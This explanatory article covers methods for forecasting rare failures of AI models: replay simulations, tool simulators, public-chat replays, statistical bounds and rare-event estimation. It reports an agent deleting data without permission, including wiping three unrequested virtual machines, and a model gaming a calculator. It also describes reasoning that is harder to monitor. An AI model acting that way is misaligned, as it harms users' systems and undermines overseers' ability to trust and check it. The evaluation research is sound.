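A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the real product or because people start having different conversations. Williams and colleagues separated the two by running a second simulation after release, in which GPT-5.4 replayed its own real conversations. Let F be the original forecast, S the rate in this second simulation and A the actual rate. Then

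F/A = (F/S) × (S/A).

S and A come from the same model and conversations, so apart from chance, S/A measures only how faithful the simulated environment is. F and S come from the same model in the same environment, so F/S measures the effect of the changed conversations. The two errors can cancel and make the forecast right by luck, for example if the environment halves the rate of some fault and the old conversations double it.

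The largest errors came mostly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the main cause was running the model with different software from the live product, a mismatch it has since fixed.

This is encouraging for the method, because engineers can improve an environment more easily than they can foresee what users will ask. But these were successive versions of the same chatbot, which people used in much the same way. If a new model could manage a user's email for the first time, old conversations would not show what people would ask it to do.

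Conversations also change while a model is in use. The typical variation in a fault's rate during one model's deployment was larger than the typical difference between successive models. This suggests replaying only the most recent conversations. However, OpenAI was also changing the models' instructions during these periods, which may explain some of the variation.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with a later model, handles the environment's errors differently, by comparing a simulation of the new model with one of the old model. If the environment halves the rate of some fault for both models, the ratio between the two simulated rates is still right. For GPT-5.4, multiplying the old model's real rate by this ratio would have improved some forecasts but not others. The forecast for harassment would have risen from 36.5 to about 54, closer to the real 63.4.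 The forecast for sexual content would have fallen from 92.1 to about 81, further from the real 110.2.

### Simulating an agent's tools

A coding agent may call hundreds of tools in one task to read files, run programs or send requests over a network. Rebuilding everything those tools depended on at the time is often impossible, and running an unreleased model on live systems is too risky.

Williams and colleagues had a second AI model play the part of the tools. When the agent asked to open a file, this model wrote what the tool would have returned. They tested the approach on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, using GPT-5.4 to simulate the tools and GPT-5.5 as the new agent. The simulator could consult four things:

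- the original session, so that the same request got the same result, including any passing network fault
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run harmless commands
- a database of past requests to tools and their results
- read-only access to network services

To measure realism, the team showed another copy of GPT-5.4 a real continuation of a session and a simulated one, and asked which was real. Without these aids, the judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. With all four, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A weak judge would also pick the simulated one about half the time, but the team had improved the judge and the simulator in turn over eight rounds. When OpenAI repeated the test for GPT-5.6 Sol, with that model as the judge, simulated sessions passed as real 42% of the time.

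When GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding sessions in simulation, it misbehaved about as often as it had in the real ones. A simulation of GPT-5.6 predicted that it would take seriously harmful actions, such as deleting data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5. Monitoring of GPT-5.6's use inside the company showed increases of similar size. In one case, a user asked it to delete three virtual machines. It could not find them, so it chose three others, stopped the programs running on them and deleted working files.

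The simulator probably works best when the new agent behaves much like the old one, because the original session then contains most of the answers the simulator needs. A more capable successor is more likely to try a completely different approach, which leaves the simulator with less information to work from.

### Replaying public conversations

Outsiders can't see OpenAI's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million chats from 2023 and 2024. Its users agreed to publication in return for free use of older OpenAI models. Williams and colleagues had three models answer 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would have the lower rate of a given fault 63.9% of the time, compared with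 50% for guessing.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five models. The correlation between forecasts and real rates was 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11. WildChat reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at close to its real rate, although the chats are older than the fault. Its errors were about 37 times as large for the six faults most closely linked to tools and longer tasks as for the rest. This is unsurprising because about two thirds of the conversations have no more than two messages from the user, and 3% consist only of a greeting.

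Public data also lets researchers compare models from companies that can't share private conversations with each other. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and asked GPT-5.4 to flag any answer it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores on Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests for serious misbehaviour in invented scenarios. The two measures ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll aren't sure why. Ordinary chats may reveal something about how a model behaves when the stakes are high, or Petri's scores may largely reflect ordinary faults.

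### What zero failures can rule out

Suppose a developer replays N conversations and finds no failures of some kind. The true rate p may still be above zero. If each conversation has the same independent chance p of a failure, the probability of seeing none is

(1 − p)ᴺ.

The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result is the one that would produce no failures 5% of the time:

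(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives

N ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/N.

If a developer tests an AI system in a million conversations and sees no failures, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is three in a million. At any higher rate, the developer would have had a better than 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. At three in a million, a service that handles 100 million conversations a day would have 300 failures a day. To lower the bound to one in 10 million, the developer would need 30 million conversations without a failure.

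A failure that really does occur once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a million of them. The chance that it appears at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 9.5%.

OpenAI gives this case as an example of what its method will usually miss, and says its experiments could not be expected to measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

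The 3/N rule also assumes that someone would notice a single failure. When Williams and colleagues searched for new kinds of misbehaviour, they assumed only that they would notice a kind that appeared at least ten times. With about 700,000 conversations, they could therefore rule out only new kinds that occur in more than about one in 35,000 conversations. The 3/N rule would have given a limit of one in 233,000.

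### Making failures more common on purpose

A developer can study rare failures with fewer trials by making them more common and then correcting for it. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, create an unsafe version of a model by altering its internal activity so that it refuses less often. They collect answers from this version and give each harmful one the weight

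probability of the answer from the original model / probability of the answer from the unsafe version.

Dividing the total weight by the number of answers gives an estimate of the original model's failure rate. For example, suppose 50 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and the original model is 10,000 times less likely to give each of those 50. The estimate is then (50 × 0.0001)/500, or one in 100,000. Finding one failure by ordinary sampling would take about 100,000 answers.

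The researchers tested the method on five small open models and 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, always choosing the most likely next word, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it answered each one 10,000 times with random sampling. The method produced about the same estimates as this brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and it could estimate rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers.

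However, checking 10,000 answers provides little evidence about much lower rates. For one request, the method estimated the chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 at five in a trillion, a figure nobody could confirm by sampling. The method also needs the model's weights and a judge that reliably recognises harm. If the original model can fail in a way that the unsafe version rarely does, the estimate will probably be too low.

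Each estimate is for a single request, and a small change in wording can alter it enormously. The Phi-4 request was for ways to make someone feel inferior because of their gender. When the researchers reworded it, the estimated chance of a harmful answer rose to about one in 700. A forecast for real use would therefore have to cover the many ways people might phrase the same request.

Another approach reaches a rare failure in stages. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use it to find prompts that make a model write extremely long or repetitive answers. In simplified form, they start with random prompts and keep the tenth that produce the longest answers. They then make small changes to these prompts, rejecting any change that brings the answer below the new minimum length, until they have a full set again. If they do this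 four times and a quarter of the final set exceeds the length they are interested in, its probability is

0.1⁴ × 0.25 = 0.000025,

or one in 40,000. The method can work with as few as 200 answers and needs no access to the model's internals. But its prompts are strings of word fragments chosen with random numbers, which need not resemble anything a user would type. Eshra and colleagues therefore warn that the results are for comparing models under the same conditions, and do not estimate how often something will happen in real use.

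For even rarer events, the choice of method can determine the estimate. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton estimated how often a random input would make a tiny model choose one particular next token. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), Parulekar and Liu studied the same problem for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Methods that search for inputs triggering the event often find none and estimate zero. A method that recombines pieces of the model's internal activity avoids zeros but tends to overestimate the probability, because it treats the pieces as independent when they are not.

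Parulekar and Liu's method, which works in stages on the model's internal activity, was usually more accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much more, the method that overestimates could score better. That method might therefore suit someone checking for catastrophic failures better than someone who has to investigate every alarm. All these tests used models with at most four layers, which are far smaller than any chatbot.

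### Extrapolating from the riskiest requests

Requests differ in how likely they are to cause a failure. Two requests may each get a safe answer on the first try, even though one would get a harmful answer once in a thousand attempts and the other once in a billion. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability of a harmful answer for each request in a sample, then use the highest estimates to predict the highest probability in a much larger set.

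Let p be the failure probability of the riskiest of n requests. The method assumes that, for large n, −ln p falls by the same proportion each time n grows tenfold. Suppose p is 0.0001 for 100 requests and 0.001 for 1,000. Then −ln p falls by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. Two more falls of a quarter bring it to 5.18 for 10,000 requests and 3.89 for 100,000, so the predicted values of p are about 0.6% and 2%.

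Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums and minimums, gives some reason to expect this pattern but does not guarantee it. The researchers fit a straight line to the ten riskiest requests, after converting their probabilities to a suitable scale. Because the fit uses only ten points, a different sample of requests can give a noticeably different forecast.

In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, the method used 900 requests to predict the risk from the riskiest of 90,000, and 86% of its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes tested, 72% were. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on the whole sample. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate. A smaller test counted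 any answer containing a key piece of information. In that test, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the riskiest request would produce such an answer in more than half of attempts.

The method assumes that future requests come from the same source as the sample. Jones and colleagues did not test it on requests from a different source, and people who want dangerous information will change their requests once they learn what works. The largest set in these tests was also less than a thousand times the size of the sample. A popular chatbot receives billions of messages, so a forecast from a few thousand requests would have to extrapolate much further than anyone has checked.

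### What to ask of a forecast

The most important check on a forecast is to compare the same method's earlier forecasts with what happened, and with the simple guess that nothing would change. OpenAI made forecasts for GPT-5.5 too, but later reported that it could not fairly check them because it had since changed the simulation. It promised to prioritise such checks. For GPT-5.6, it reported that the simulation reproduced the known behaviour of GPT-5.5 with median errors of a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. That tests the environment, but not whether the old conversations resemble the new ones.

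Who does the checking also matters. In November 2026, the outside research group Transluce announced an agreement with OpenAI to examine the company's internal alignment tests (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). Transluce staff will work at OpenAI for six weeks and report publicly on how well the tests capture behaviour such as deception.

A reader should ask what information the grader has and how often it is wrong. Suppose a fault occurs once in 100,000 answers, and the grader wrongly flags one good answer in 10,000. About 10 of every 11 flagged answers will then be false alarms. Checking the forecast with the same grader after release will repeat these mistakes, so the forecast will wrongly look accurate.

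Many of OpenAI's graders also read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, because the answer alone may not show whether the model knew it was false. According to the news site Transformer, the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is much harder to monitor than that of earlier models. If a new model's reasoning reveals less, its measured rate of dishonesty can fall even if its behaviour stays the same.

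When a developer reports changes in many faults, some of those changes will be due to chance. In the GPT-5.6 report, OpenAI counted a change as significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 10% of the time, and did not adjust for the number of faults it tested. If none of 20 faults had really changed, up to two would still be expected to count as significant.

The forecast should state how many conversations it covers and which kinds it leaves out. "No cases found" means a rate below about one in 33,000 if the developer replayed 100,000 conversations, and below about one in 333,000 if it replayed a million. If the sample contained no conversations in which the model was connected to a company's own files and payment system, neither figure applies to a company that uses the model that way.
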